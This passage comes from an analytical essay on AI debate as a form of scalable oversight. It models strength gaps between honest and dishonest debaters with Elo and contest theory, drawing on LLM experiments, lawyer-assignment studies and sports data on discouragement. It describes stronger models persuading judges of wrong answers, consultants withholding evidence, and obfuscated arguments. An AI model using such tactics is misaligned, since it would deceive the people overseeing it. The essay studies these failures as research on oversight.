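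Sampling error is too small to change the main result. Each match had 582 debates, so if the debates were independent, the standard error on 18.1% is about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the limit for the first match between 30% and 42%.

In the last row of the table, both sides were the same model, but the dishonest copy wrote sixteen versions of each argument and the honest copy wrote one. That difference alone made the honest copy lose more often than it won.

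### Fitting the contest model

The 36% limit is based on the assumption that GPT-3.5-Turbo never won when it was lying. An estimate from the contest model can replace that assumption, although Khan and colleagues did not calculate one.

1. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo led the judge to the right answer 75.6% of the time. That means odds of 3.1 to 1 for the honest side, or a truth advantage A of about 196 Elo points.
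2. For a strength gap of G points, the model's Elo formula gives the weaker side's chance of winning when it is honest. Replacing A with −A gives its chance when it is dishonest.
3. The average of these two probabilities has to be 18.1%, which gives G ≈ 330.

On this estimate, GPT-3.5-Turbo won about 32% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo when it was honest and 5% when it was dishonest. GPT-4-Turbo therefore won about two-thirds of the debates in which it was the dishonest side.

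Averaged over both arrangements, the honest side won about 64% of the time, compared with 75.6% when the debaters were equally strong. Even without relying on the contest model, the average was at most 68%. As in the earlier worked example, the average is much higher than the weaker side's win rate when it is honest.

Converting the 18.1% directly into a rating difference would give only 262 points, but the strength gap is larger than that. Arguing for the correct answer helps the weaker debater in some debates and the stronger one in others, and averaging the two cases makes the debaters look more evenly matched than they are. For this reason, overall Elo ratings from debates with correct answers will generally understate strength gaps.

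The first step is the weakest, because it applies GPT-4-Turbo's truth advantage to a match with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the tournament, less persuasive models gained less from being right. If being right was worth only 100 points in this match, the strength gap would be about 280 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo would have won about 26% when honest. If it was worth nothing, GPT-3.5-Turbo would have won 18%. So the honest win rate was between 18% and 36%, unless being right was a disadvantage. The organisers calculated 80 separate win rates, one for each assignment of sides, which would settle the question, but the published table combines them into 40.

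The models' reluctance to lie probably affects how far these numbers carry over to other debates. They often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so the organisers chose tempting wrong answers and adjusted the instructions to make this less common. A model without this reluctance would be a stronger dishonest debater. In a later experiment, Carro and colleagues (2026) forbade their debaters to concede.

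Second, the ratings come from AI judges. In a separate experiment, people judged self-play debates by two of the lower-rated entrants, Claude 2.1 (best of 4) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 16). AI judges had rated these two 139 points apart, but people's results with them were very similar. People were more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo than with either, so they benefit from better debaters. But a strength gap measured with AI judges may be larger or smaller with human judges.

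### How much extra sampling helps

The tournament also allows a rough estimate of decisiveness, r, because in some matches the two sides differed only in how many versions of an argument they wrote. If effort is proportional to the number of versions, the contest model predicts a rating difference of 400·r·log₁₀ N when one side writes N times as many. Against a copy of itself that wrote one version, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 62% of the time when it wrote four versions and 77% when it wrote sixteen, which implies r ≈ 0.36 and r ≈ 0.44 respectively. The true values are probably somewhat higher, since averaging over sides makes the gap look smaller.

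Extra samples helped GPT-4-Turbo much less. Sixteen samples beat four only 53% of the time, which implies r ≈ 0.1, and there was no measurable difference between 8, 16 and 32. A single r therefore does not describe the whole tournament. The models may differ because GPT-3.5-Turbo's arguments varied more in quality, so choosing among them helped more, while GPT-4-Turbo's first attempt was already close to its best.

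Extra computation may help a weaker honest debater more than it helps its opponent. In debates, single-sample GPT-4-Turbo beat single-sample Claude 2.1 58% of the time. But when Claude 2.1 used four samples and a round of critiques, it beat single-sample GPT-4-Turbo 55% of the time. Extra computation did not always close the gap. Even with sixteen samples, GPT-3.5-Turbo won only 42% of its debates against single-sample Claude 2.1.

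### Beyond reading comprehension

All of these results come from one kind of question, where the judge depends on the debaters for information. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in 2024. Some were extractive, meaning the debaters had an article the judge could not see. In closed tasks, such as mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

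The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 sampling. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 sampled cross-play pairings, with an equal number from each dataset. As in the earlier tournament, each debater received separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. Every debater had a higher rating when it argued for the correct answer, so the truth advantage does not seem to be limited to science-fiction stories.

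That advantage grew much less consistently with skill. On extractive tasks it seemed to increase slightly as debaters became more persuasive, but on closed tasks there was no clear trend. Judge accuracy followed a similar pattern, improving somewhat with debater skill on extractive tasks and differing little between debaters on closed ones. Best-of-4 sampling made Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive but did not make judges significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the stronger relationship found in 2023 may not generalise well.

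On closed tasks the debaters' ratings were also closer together. In the contest model, the strength gap G is then smaller while the truth advantage A remains positive, so a weaker honest debater should be less likely to lose. But the ratings were probably closer because the judge could often work out the answer without help. The judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, was at least as capable as any of the debaters, and in the study's main experiments it was less accurate on closed tasks after reading a debate than when it answered alone. A strong liar would find it hard to mislead a judge that needs no debaters, but scalable oversight is meant for judges that do need help.

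The cross-play sample is also small. Its 512 pairings are divided among ten possible pairs of debaters, so each pair has only about 50, spread over all the datasets. Each debate consisted only of opening arguments written simultaneously, so neither side could respond to the other. The study therefore doesn't test Irving and colleagues' conjecture about refuting lies. It shows that it's easier to make a case for the truth than for a falsehood, but not whether a weaker debater would catch a stronger one's mistakes.

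### When the honest side doesn't believe its own case

In these experiments, "honest" means arguing for the correct answer, whatever the debater believes. This matters most when a model is wrong. Suppose a developer has a model answer a question and then asks a copy of the model to argue against that answer. If the answer is wrong, the copy is on the honest side, but it probably shares the original's mistake and has to defend something it considers false.

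Kenton and colleagues studied this arrangement and called it open debate. One debater defends the answer the model would have given on its own, and a copy of the model defends the alternative. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of extractive questions and 84% of closed ones. When it was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice in open debate than in open consultancy, where nobody argued against it. When it was right, judges were somewhat less accurate in open debate. So a debater can give the judge useful arguments for the correct answer even when it would have chosen the wrong one itself.

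But believing one's case does seem to help. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measured the opinions of four models on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. The researchers put each question to each model five times, reworded it, and discarded questions on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145. Every pair of models then debated every question from both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the side they believed.

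Better arguments don't explain this advantage. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones against the debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. Part of the advantage may come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It picked the same position in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question, regardless of who argued for it, and the researchers attribute this largely to its prior beliefs. If those beliefs resemble the debaters', a model arguing for its own opinion is usually also arguing for the judge's. The experiment can't separate the effect of arguing for one's own opinion from the effect of agreeing with the judge.

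When debaters are unequal, the two effects could add up. Suppose a newer, more capable model sincerely believes a wrong answer, and an older model has to argue for the correct one. If the older model shares the mistake, it is both less capable and arguing against its own belief. Letting debaters choose their own side may not solve this, because in the same experiment, models often abandoned their own opinion when told that the judge was likely to disagree with it.

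The study also measured strength gaps between more recent models. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates and was rated 111 points, compared with 13 for Claude Sonnet 4 and below zero for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of the questions had a correct answer, so these debates can't be used to measure the truth advantage. As a rough extrapolation, the 98-point gap between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 would cancel out the truth advantage on questions where equal debaters lead the judge to the right answer 64% of the time. On harder questions, an honest Claude Sonnet 4 would be more likely to lose than win against a dishonest o3.

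### Giving only one side more computation

In a more recent experiment, Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, varied the two sides' effort separately. One instance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a solution to a problem, and another criticised it. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The problems were programming tasks, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, all of which the researchers could check automatically.

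For each problem, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and the judge scored every pair of solution and critique. From these scores they could calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the best of n solutions and the critic answered with the best of m critiques, for any n and m. They measured how often the selected solution was correct.

On the programming tasks, when there was no critic, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, because the judge preferred some wrong solutions to correct ones. Adding a critic prevented this. Optimising the critic made almost no further difference on average. A critic that wrote only one critique did about as well as one that chose the best of ten, even when the proposer chose the best of twenty solutions.

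This result and the 2023 tournament's could both be right, even though the honest side in the tournament was likely to lose when it had one sample against sixteen. In the tournament, the side with more samples was looking for the most persuasive case for a fixed answer, which was wrong half the time. The proposer was choosing among genuine attempts to solve a problem, so its extra samples could also turn up a correct solution. The unoptimised critic was also less limited than it sounds, because the calculation averaged the judge's scores over all 50 critiques of each solution. A follow-up in the same post found that this averaging had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging critiques had little effect in most settings. A critic that could write only one critique would not have had this benefit.

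The average also hides differences between problems. On five of the ten programming tasks, stronger critics did help, mainly because they were more likely to find a specific input on which the program failed. One task concerned a random walk on a tree with several arms, and the proposed program used an incorrect formula. A weak critic tried some small cases, decided that the formula matched them by accident, and left the judge thinking that the program was probably right. A stronger critic took the case of two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, calculated that the answer should be 4, and completely convinced the judge that the program was wrong. The correct value is 5, so the critique reached the right conclusion with a wrong calculation, and the judge did not notice the error.

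On another task, no critic could find a failing input, and optimising the critic reduced accuracy. This fits the idea that a debater's strength matters most near the limit of its ability. If every critic can find the flaw, or none can, more effort achieves little. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main analysis and does not rule out stronger critics helping on harder problems, or against a proposer under much more pressure to win.

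An honest critic also seems to need a minimum level of skill to be useful. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. Having a critic also made those judges much less likely to check the solution themselves. In both pairings the critic was as strong as the proposer, so the experiment did not test a strength gap between debaters. But a developer who wants to use an older, trusted model as the critic could first test whether it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. If it isn't, it probably won't help much against a stronger opponent.

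## What happens when human advocates are unequal

A lawyer's effect on a verdict is usually hard to measure because lawyers and clients choose each other, and a lawyer with a good record may have taken easier cases. A few places in the United States avoid this problem by assigning lawyers to poor defendants in rotation, regardless of the facts of the case. Economists can then see what happens when the defense lawyer changes and the prosecution stays the same, which self-play experiments cannot show.

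### Lawyers assigned in rotation

In Philadelphia, every fifth murder defendant who cannot afford a lawyer goes to the public defender's office, and judges appoint private lawyers for the rest. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared the outcomes of 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The two groups had similar ages and criminal records. Many defendants later changed lawyers, so Anderson and Heaton compared them by original assignment, then scaled up the difference to account for the switching.

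About 56.5% of defendants with an appointed lawyer were convicted of murder. A public defender lowered that by 11 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of a life sentence by 16 points, from about 26%, and cut the expected time in prison by 24%. The chance of a conviction on at least one charge hardly changed from 80%. The effect on life sentences is well established statistically, but the effect on murder convictions is not. Its margin of error runs from almost zero to 22 points, and it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

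Comparisons of defendants within a single case also favor public defenders. In each of 89 Philadelphia cases, one defendant had a public defender and the other an appointed lawyer. The public defenders won full acquittals for 25 clients and the appointed lawyers for 16. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compared co-defendants in San Francisco and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22%.

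The Philadelphia study also shows why the rotation matters. When Anderson and Heaton ignored the rotation and used the standard method of adjusting for defendants' known characteristics, the estimated effect on murder convictions disappeared.

Public defenders had more resources than the appointed lawyers, so a difference in their results does not necessarily reflect a difference in skill. Public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs and had their own investigators. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, however many hours it took. Judges and lawyers told the researchers that appointed lawyers prepared less. In the contest model's terms, the study measures the combined effect of the strength gap and a difference in effort.

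*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) comes closer to measuring individual ability, because all 76 lawyers worked in the same public defender's office in Las Vegas. Team leaders assigned lawyers to hearing dates months in advance, before anyone knew which cases would fall on those dates. Across 11,866 felony cases, 39% of defendants went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of lawyers at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of those at the 10th.

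Some of that 14-point gap is probably luck. The lawyers averaged only about 156 cases each, and the published test statistic implies that chance accounts for around 40% of the variance between them. If the 14 points include this chance variation, the real gap is closer to 11. For sentence length, the paper gives the gap between the same two percentiles as 5.8 months in one place and 1.2 months in another.

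A more recent study, *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026), found a smaller effect in less serious cases. It examined 20,895 misdemeanour charges in Travis County, Texas, where 180 private lawyers took cases in rotation. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal, which averaged 53%, by 6 percentage points.

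The two studies differ on which lawyers are better. In Las Vegas, ten more years of experience shortened the average sentence by 17%, and the lawyer's law school made no measurable difference. In Texas, the better lawyers had less experience and were less likely to have attended a top law school. Credentials therefore seem to be a poor predictor of an advocate's strength.

### Lawyers and language models on the same scale

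These results can be converted into Elo points, the scale used for language models in the previous section, using only the odds of each outcome with the weaker and the stronger lawyer. None of the three studies does this conversion. For Las Vegas and Texas, the table assumes that the two percentiles are equally far from the average.

| Study | Weaker and stronger advocate | Change in outcome | Difference in Elo points |
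| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderson and Heaton | Appointed lawyer, public defender | Murder conviction falls from 56.5% to 45.5% | 77 |
| Abrams and Yoon | 10th percentile, 90th percentile | Jail or prison falls from 46% to 32% | 103, or about 80 after allowing for luck |
| Mikdash and colleagues | 10th percentile, 90th percentile | Dismissal rises from 50% to 56% | 42 |

The gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo in the 2023 tournament was about 330 points by the earlier estimate. The measured gaps between lawyers are probably too small, because in many cases the evidence determines the outcome whoever appears for the defence, and averaging those cases with closer ones makes the lawyers look more alike. But even if the true gaps were twice as large as measured, they would be smaller than the gap between the two models. Lawyers all have to qualify, and the Texas county also required at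 least a year of criminal practice, but no such minimum limits how far apart two AI systems can be.

Mikdash and colleagues also report that their results come mostly from legally ambiguous cases. The contest formula predicts this even if the gap between the two lawyers is the same in every case. An advantage of 100 points raises a 50% chance of winning to 64%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. This is bad news for AI oversight, since people would use debate mainly on questions that the judge finds hard to settle.

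### Why these studies cannot show who was right

A public defender who prevents a murder conviction may have saved an innocent person or helped a murderer. The court records don't show which, because nobody has an independent record of who was guilty.

Random assignment does allow a weaker conclusion, which Anderson and Heaton do not draw. The two groups of defendants should contain the same share of murderers, so if their conviction rates differ by 11 points, at least one rate must differ from that share. The gap between a group's conviction rate and its true share of murderers cannot be larger than its rate of wrong outcomes. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 11 points, so at least one group had the wrong outcome in 5.5% of cases or more. If the 11-point effect is real, the system made mistakes that depended on the lawyer, but the data cannot show whether the stronger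 lawyers caused or prevented them.

Many of these cases ended in a plea bargain, so "wrong outcome" is a loose term here. Public defenders' clients in Philadelphia were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders persuaded more clients to admit to a lesser charge, which spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. In Las Vegas, far fewer than 5% of felony cases reached trial. Much of a lawyer's effectiveness therefore came from skill at negotiating with prosecutors and winning clients' trust, which a debater addressing a judge doesn't need.

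### Experiments where the truth is known

In a laboratory, experimenters set the facts, so they can check whether a procedure brings them out. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, gave one party to a dispute a fact it would prefer to hide. The parties questioned each other under the adversarial procedure, while the judge asked the questions under the inquisitorial one.

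When the other party knew nothing about the hidden fact, the judge's questions revealed more, but when it had a hint, the adversarial procedure did. A party has a strong motive to expose its opponent, but it needs at least a little information to know what to ask. The parties here differed in information rather than skill, but the result suggests that a weaker honest debater can be useful without matching its opponent, as long as it knows enough to ask the right questions. The AI critics that Elasky and colleagues tested also needed some minimum skill to be useful.

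By the same logic, Anderson and Heaton propose letting the defence question witnesses before trial. In most American criminal cases, the defence first meets many of the prosecution's witnesses at trial, which rewards lawyers who can cross-examine without preparation. Earlier questioning would make the verdict depend less on that talent. The equivalent in AI debate might be to show the weaker debater its opponent's evidence before it has to reply.

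In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, Block and Parker (2000) found that when the decisive fact stayed hidden, decision makers were more inclined to divide the money equally after an adversarial hearing than after an inquisitorial one. An equal split limits how wrong the decision can be when neither side has proved its case. A judge who has to choose between two answers cannot split the difference, so any small advantage in persuasiveness may decide the verdict.

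Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins tested whether competition makes experts more truthful. Their paper *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008) found that competing experts told the truth often enough for jurors to make better decisions, although game theory had predicted otherwise. Their *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009) found that competing testimony alone did not bring unsophisticated subjects up to the level of sophisticated ones. These experiments concern the judge gap more than the strength gap, since they compare different kinds of jurors rather than stronger and weaker experts.

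### People debating for AI oversight

Researchers have also used people as stand-ins for AI debaters, and the first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the correct answer to a question and one for an incorrect one. Judges who had not read the full text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them, though passages that people had picked out from the text did help.

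A second paper from the same year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did no better than without the arguments. Neither experiment compared strong and weak advocates, but both show that having a person argue for the truth is not enough, even when their opponent has no built-in advantage.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters had read the story, could show the judge short quotations from it, and could continue for several rounds while the judge asked questions. Judges picked the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy.

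The human debates differed from the 2022 experiments in several ways, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the debaters' skill and how much from the longer exchange. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence about skill. Michael and colleagues treat the people as the more skilled debaters, and conclude that greater skill makes judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. But the two debaters were either both human or both GPT-4, so the study never tested a skilled liar against an unskilled honest debater.

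The study's analysis of judges' mistakes gives some idea of what such a mismatch would do. Errors by the honest debater accounted for 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates. Since 16% of all verdicts were wrong, the honest side lost about 7% of debates through its own errors. A flawless honest debater could therefore have raised accuracy from 84% to about 91% at most, while a weaker one would presumably have made more errors and lost more often. In consultancy, 52% of the wrong verdicts occurred because the consultant kept the relevant evidence from the judge, and a more skilled consultant would be better at doing this.

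The GPT-4 result is now mainly of historical interest. Within a year, debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo were helping human judges in Khan and colleagues' study, and by 2026 *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported that AI had overtaken expert human persuaders. Human debaters can no longer serve as an example of the strongest debaters a judge might face. They also lack the time and patience to write sixteen versions of every argument and submit the best one, as an AI system can. Even so, dishonest debaters in other human debates worked out how to use obfuscated arguments.

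The contest model can combine the human debates with the lawyer studies, although the tasks are so different that the result is only illustrative. An 84% success rate between equally skilled debaters implies that arguing for the truth is worth about 288 Elo points. If the honest debater were 100 points weaker than the liar, roughly the largest gap in the table of lawyers, it would still win about 75% of the time. If it were 330 points weaker, as GPT-3.5-Turbo was against GPT-4-Turbo, it would win about 44% of the time.

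## Whether the weaker side stops trying

The appointed lawyers in Philadelphia had a reason to prepare less because they earned nothing for extra hours. Contest theory gives another reason to try less, called the discouragement effect. When the opponent is far ahead, extra work is unlikely to change the result. If this effect occurs in AI debate, a weak honest side will argue less well than it could.

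### Effort in an uneven contest

In the contest model, each side puts in effort worth r·p(1−p)·V, where p is the honest side's chance of winning and V is the value of the prize. The product p(1−p) is largest when the chances are even. At r = 1, each side's effort is worth 25% of the prize in an even contest, 9% when the weaker side has a 10% chance of winning, and about 2% when it has a 2% chance.

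Each side spends more when the chances of winning are closer to even. With a truth advantage of θ = 2 and equally strong debaters, the honest side is the favourite and each side spends 22% of V. If the liar is twice as strong, the chances are even and spending rises to 25%. Spending falls well below 22% only when the liar is much stronger, such as 14% when the liar is ten times as strong (k = 10). A moderately stronger liar should therefore make both sides try slightly harder.

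Discouragement doesn't change who wins in this model, because both sides cut their spending in the same proportion. The judge just sees less argument.

The all-pay auction, in which the side that makes more effort wins for certain, is harsher on the underdog. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, set out its equilibrium for players who value the prize differently. Suppose that the prize is worth 1 to the stronger side and 0.5 to the weaker side:

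1. The weaker side never spends more than 0.5, since it would then lose money even by winning. The stronger side can therefore guarantee itself a profit of 0.5 by spending just over 0.5.
2. As in the raffle-like contests where r is too high for the formula, no fixed pair of efforts is stable. Both sides randomise, here between 0 and 0.5.
3. The stronger side will only randomise if every amount in that range earns it the same profit, 0.5. Spending b earns it the probability that the weaker side spends less than b, minus b. That probability must therefore be 0.5 + b. Even when b is close to zero it is 0.5, which means that the weaker side stays out half the time.
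4. The weaker side must do equally well by entering and by staying out, so its average profit is zero. This requires the stronger side to spend less than b with probability 2b, spreading its effort evenly between 0 and 0.5.

When the weaker side enters, its effort is spread evenly over the same range as its opponent's, so it wins half of those contests and 25% overall. Across all contests, the stronger side's effort averages 0.25 and the weaker side's averages 0.125, for a total of 0.375. If the prize were worth 1 to both, each side's effort would average 0.5, for a total of 1.

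Halving the value of the prize has the same effect as doubling the costs, so this is also a debate with equal stakes and a strength gap of k = 2. "Effort" then means the amount of argument each side produces. The table compares the all-pay auction with the raffle-like contest (r = 1) by applying their formulas to debaters whose costs differ by a factor of k, with no truth advantage.

| Strength gap, k | Raffle: weaker side wins | Raffle: total argument | All-pay: weaker side stays out | All-pay: weaker side wins | All-pay: total argument |
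| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | never | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 0.375 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.20 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.16 |

A twofold gap between the sides reduces the total amount of argument by a third in the raffle and by more than 60% in the all-pay auction. In the all-pay auction, the weaker side also sometimes says nothing, which never happens in the raffle. When the silent side is the honest one, the judge hears only the dishonest side, as in a consultancy.

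### Removing the strongest contestant

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries showed in 1993 that excluding the strongest contestant from an all-pay auction can increase total effort. If a third contestant who values the prize at 0.45 joins the example, they stay out while the strongest contestant takes part, and total spending remains 0.375. Without the strongest contestant, the other two are almost evenly matched and spend about 0.43 between them. Baye and colleagues applied this to lobbying, where a politician who wants as much money as possible from lobbyists may do best to turn away the one who values the favour most.

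Gale and Stegeman argue that this result depends on the highest bidder always winning. They suggest requiring the strongest contestant to win by a set margin. In the two-player example, with a margin just under 0.5, the stronger contestant adds the margin to whatever it would have spent, and total spending rises to almost 0.875. Excluding the stronger contestant is then never worthwhile. But the weaker side spends exactly what it did before and still wins 25% of the time, so all the extra effort comes from the stronger side. That benefits a politician collecting money, but it doesn't help an honest debater who is losing to a stronger liar.

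Exclusion has limited use in AI oversight for a similar reason. Replacing the strongest model with a weaker one might produce a livelier debate, but the judge would lose the strongest model's arguments on the questions where it was right. And if the strongest model's answers are the ones that need checking, a debate that excludes it no longer checks them.

### Golfers facing Tiger Woods

The best-known evidence of discouragement outside the laboratory comes from professional golf. The economist Jennifer Brown studied tournaments on the American men's tour between 1999 and 2006, when Tiger Woods dominated it. The winner of a tour event receives 18% of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8%, so a golfer with little hope of beating Woods has less to gain from extra effort.

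The top 20 golfers scored about six strokes worse in tournaments Woods entered, but he may have preferred harder courses. Brown therefore compared each golfer's scores on the same course in different years, and adjusted for factors such as weather and prize money. Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse* reports her main result, that golfers scored 0.8 strokes worse over a four-round tournament when Woods played, with a stronger effect on top-ranked players. She calculated that this earned Woods an extra $6 million. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that the other golfers did not seem to take more risks, and that the effect disappeared when Woods was playing badly. Both findings support Brown's explanation that the others were trying less hard.

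In 2014, Connolly and Rendleman found that the result was sensitive to which tournaments were included, and that Brown had overstated its precision. Her margins of error allowed for a golfer having a good or bad season, but not for conditions that affect everyone in a tournament, such as the position of the holes or the dampness of the grass. If Woods happened to play in a few tournaments where conditions were unusually difficult, the hundreds of bad scores they caused could look like separate evidence.

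Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the analysis with more tournaments and allowed for both kinds of correlation. They estimated that the top 20 golfers did 0.68 strokes worse in the first round when Woods was playing, a result of borderline statistical significance. Over a whole tournament the estimate was 1.1 strokes, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 strokes. They conclude that there is little robust evidence for the effect, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out one as large as Brown's.

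They then looked for the same effect among the rivals of three other dominant athletes: Annika Sörenstam in women's golf, and Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in alpine skiing. All three were further ahead of their rivals than Woods was, at least by some measures, and skiing concentrates its prize money even more heavily on the top finishers than golf does. None of them had a clear effect on highly ranked rivals. When Maier raced in the men's downhill, unranked skiers were about 8 percentage points more likely to finish, which does not suggest that they had given up.

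Even if golfers play worse against Woods, the reason may be nerves. In an earlier study by Connolly and Rendleman, *Dominance, Intimidation, and 'Choking' on the PGA Tour* (2008), having Woods in the tournament added only 0.051 strokes per round to other players' scores, but playing alongside him added 0.462. A player who thought the tournament wasn't worth the effort would presumably hold back wherever Woods was on the course. However, Babington and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo that used the tour's partly random pairings and found no harm from being paired with Woods.

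### Closer parallels to debate

A golf tournament is only loosely comparable to a debate because it has many players and many prizes. Golfers who cannot beat Woods can still compete for second place. In the theory that Babington and colleagues use, a stronger opponent always reduces the weaker player's effort in a two-player contest, but in a larger contest this happens only if the opponent is strong enough.

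Chess is a better comparison because each game has exactly two players. Bilen and Matros (2023), in *The Queen's Gambit*, used a chess engine to measure the size of the mistakes in more than 2 million moves from about 25,000 elite tournament games. They studied the opponents of five dominant players, including Bobby Fischer, Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. A strong opponent might cause mistakes just by creating difficult positions, so they trained a neural network to estimate how complex each position was. Players made more mistakes than expected against a dominant player, even in games of similar complexity.

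The effect on games between two other players in the same tournament depended on how far ahead the dominant player was. When the gap was small, the others played better than usual, especially those ranked just below the dominant player. When it was large, the top players made more mistakes and lost more games. Bilen and Matros suggest that players still believe they can win the tournament when the gap is small. This fits the contest model's prediction that effort is highest when the chances are close to even, but mistakes measure effort only indirectly. Bilen and Matros attribute the extra mistakes in games against the dominant player to intimidation and choking under pressure.

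According to Bilen and Matros, participants in Topcoder's online programming contests tended to avoid competitions with top performers, which is close to what the all-pay model predicts for the weaker side. Another study of programmers found that more competition reduced the performance of less skilled participants and improved that of more skilled ones.

Laboratory experiments can measure effort directly, because the experimenter sets each player's costs and records what they spend. Unequal players generally spend less than equal ones, as the theory predicts, although people also tend to overspend. A 2013 study by Herbertz and Sliwka, which Babington and colleagues cite, also found that participants made less effort when someone else was favoured to win. However, a low bid does not necessarily mean that a player is discouraged, because more risk-averse people spent less in a 1991 experiment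 by Millner and Pratt, who also ran the $8 contests described earlier.

One explanation for the overspending is that people enjoy winning for its own sake. In the contest model, this would make V larger for both sides, so spending would rise at every level of inequality. An uneven contest would still reduce spending by the same percentage. People can therefore spend more than the theory predicts and still be discouraged by a stronger opponent.

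### What discouragement could mean for an AI

A language model that has only been told to argue for an answer gains nothing by writing less when it is losing. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low win rate against GPT-4-Turbo in the 2023 tournament is therefore more likely due to weaker arguments than to reduced effort. We can learn little about such a model from the evidence on golf and chess, particularly if the players' nerves are the cause.

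Models conceded in the tournament because they were reluctant to defend a wrong answer, not because a stronger opponent discouraged them. This helps the judge, since most concessions come from the dishonest side.

The 2018 debate proposal allows either side to resign, which is riskier for the honest side when it is weaker. It may give up a debate it could have won because it fails to see a good reply that would change the judge's mind. An experimenter can prevent this by requiring both sides to use all their turns, though that does not give the weaker side anything better to say.

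Hiding information might also keep a weaker side from giving up too soon. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Chasing Contests*, model a research race in which the leader needs one more breakthrough to win and the chaser needs two. The leader tends to procrastinate. If the organiser announces the chaser's first breakthrough, the leader starts working sooner, which makes it less worthwhile for the chaser to continue. If the organiser keeps it secret, the chaser continues for at least as long as it would if the breakthrough were announced. The equivalent in a debate would be to hide the judge's changing opinion from the debaters until the end. But the benefit in Chen and Liu's race comes from the leader putting off work, and a language model following a prompt doesn't obviously do anything similar.

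Training can produce discouragement in the economists' sense if developers penalize debaters for each token they write. At r = 1, arguing 1% harder raises the chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points in an even debate, but by only 0.02 points for a side with a 2% chance. A length penalty that has little effect on an even debate could therefore train a much weaker debater to write almost nothing.

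### Losing without learning

Even without such a penalty, a debater that almost always loses may have trouble learning. One common method of reinforcement learning (training by reward) has the model try each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. If every attempt receives the same reward, the comparison doesn't show which arguments were better, so the model learns nothing from that question.

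Suppose a debater attempts each question eight times, receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and learns nothing from a question if all eight results are the same. A weaker debater that wins 2% of the time has about an 85% chance (0.98⁸) of losing all eight attempts, so it learns something from only about 15% of questions. If its opponent wins 40% of the time, the chance of eight identical results is less than 2%, and it learns something from more than 98% of questions.

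These figures assume that the debater has the same chance of winning on every question. If some questions are easier than others, an even larger share will produce identical results. For example, a debater that wins 80% of the time on half the questions and never on the other half would average 40%, but it would learn nothing from the second half.

If a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, the variance of the reward is p(1−p), where p is the probability of winning. The same term determines how much effort each side makes in the contest model. It shrinks as the contest becomes more uneven, so people have less reason to try and a learning algorithm has less variation to learn from. The comparison with discouragement is an inference from this arithmetic, not a result from contest theory.

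When the weaker side loses all eight times, the stronger side wins all eight and learns just as little. Training could therefore leave the strength gap in place rather than widen it. This is a problem if the honest side is the weaker one, because it stops getting better at refuting its opponent while it is still losing.

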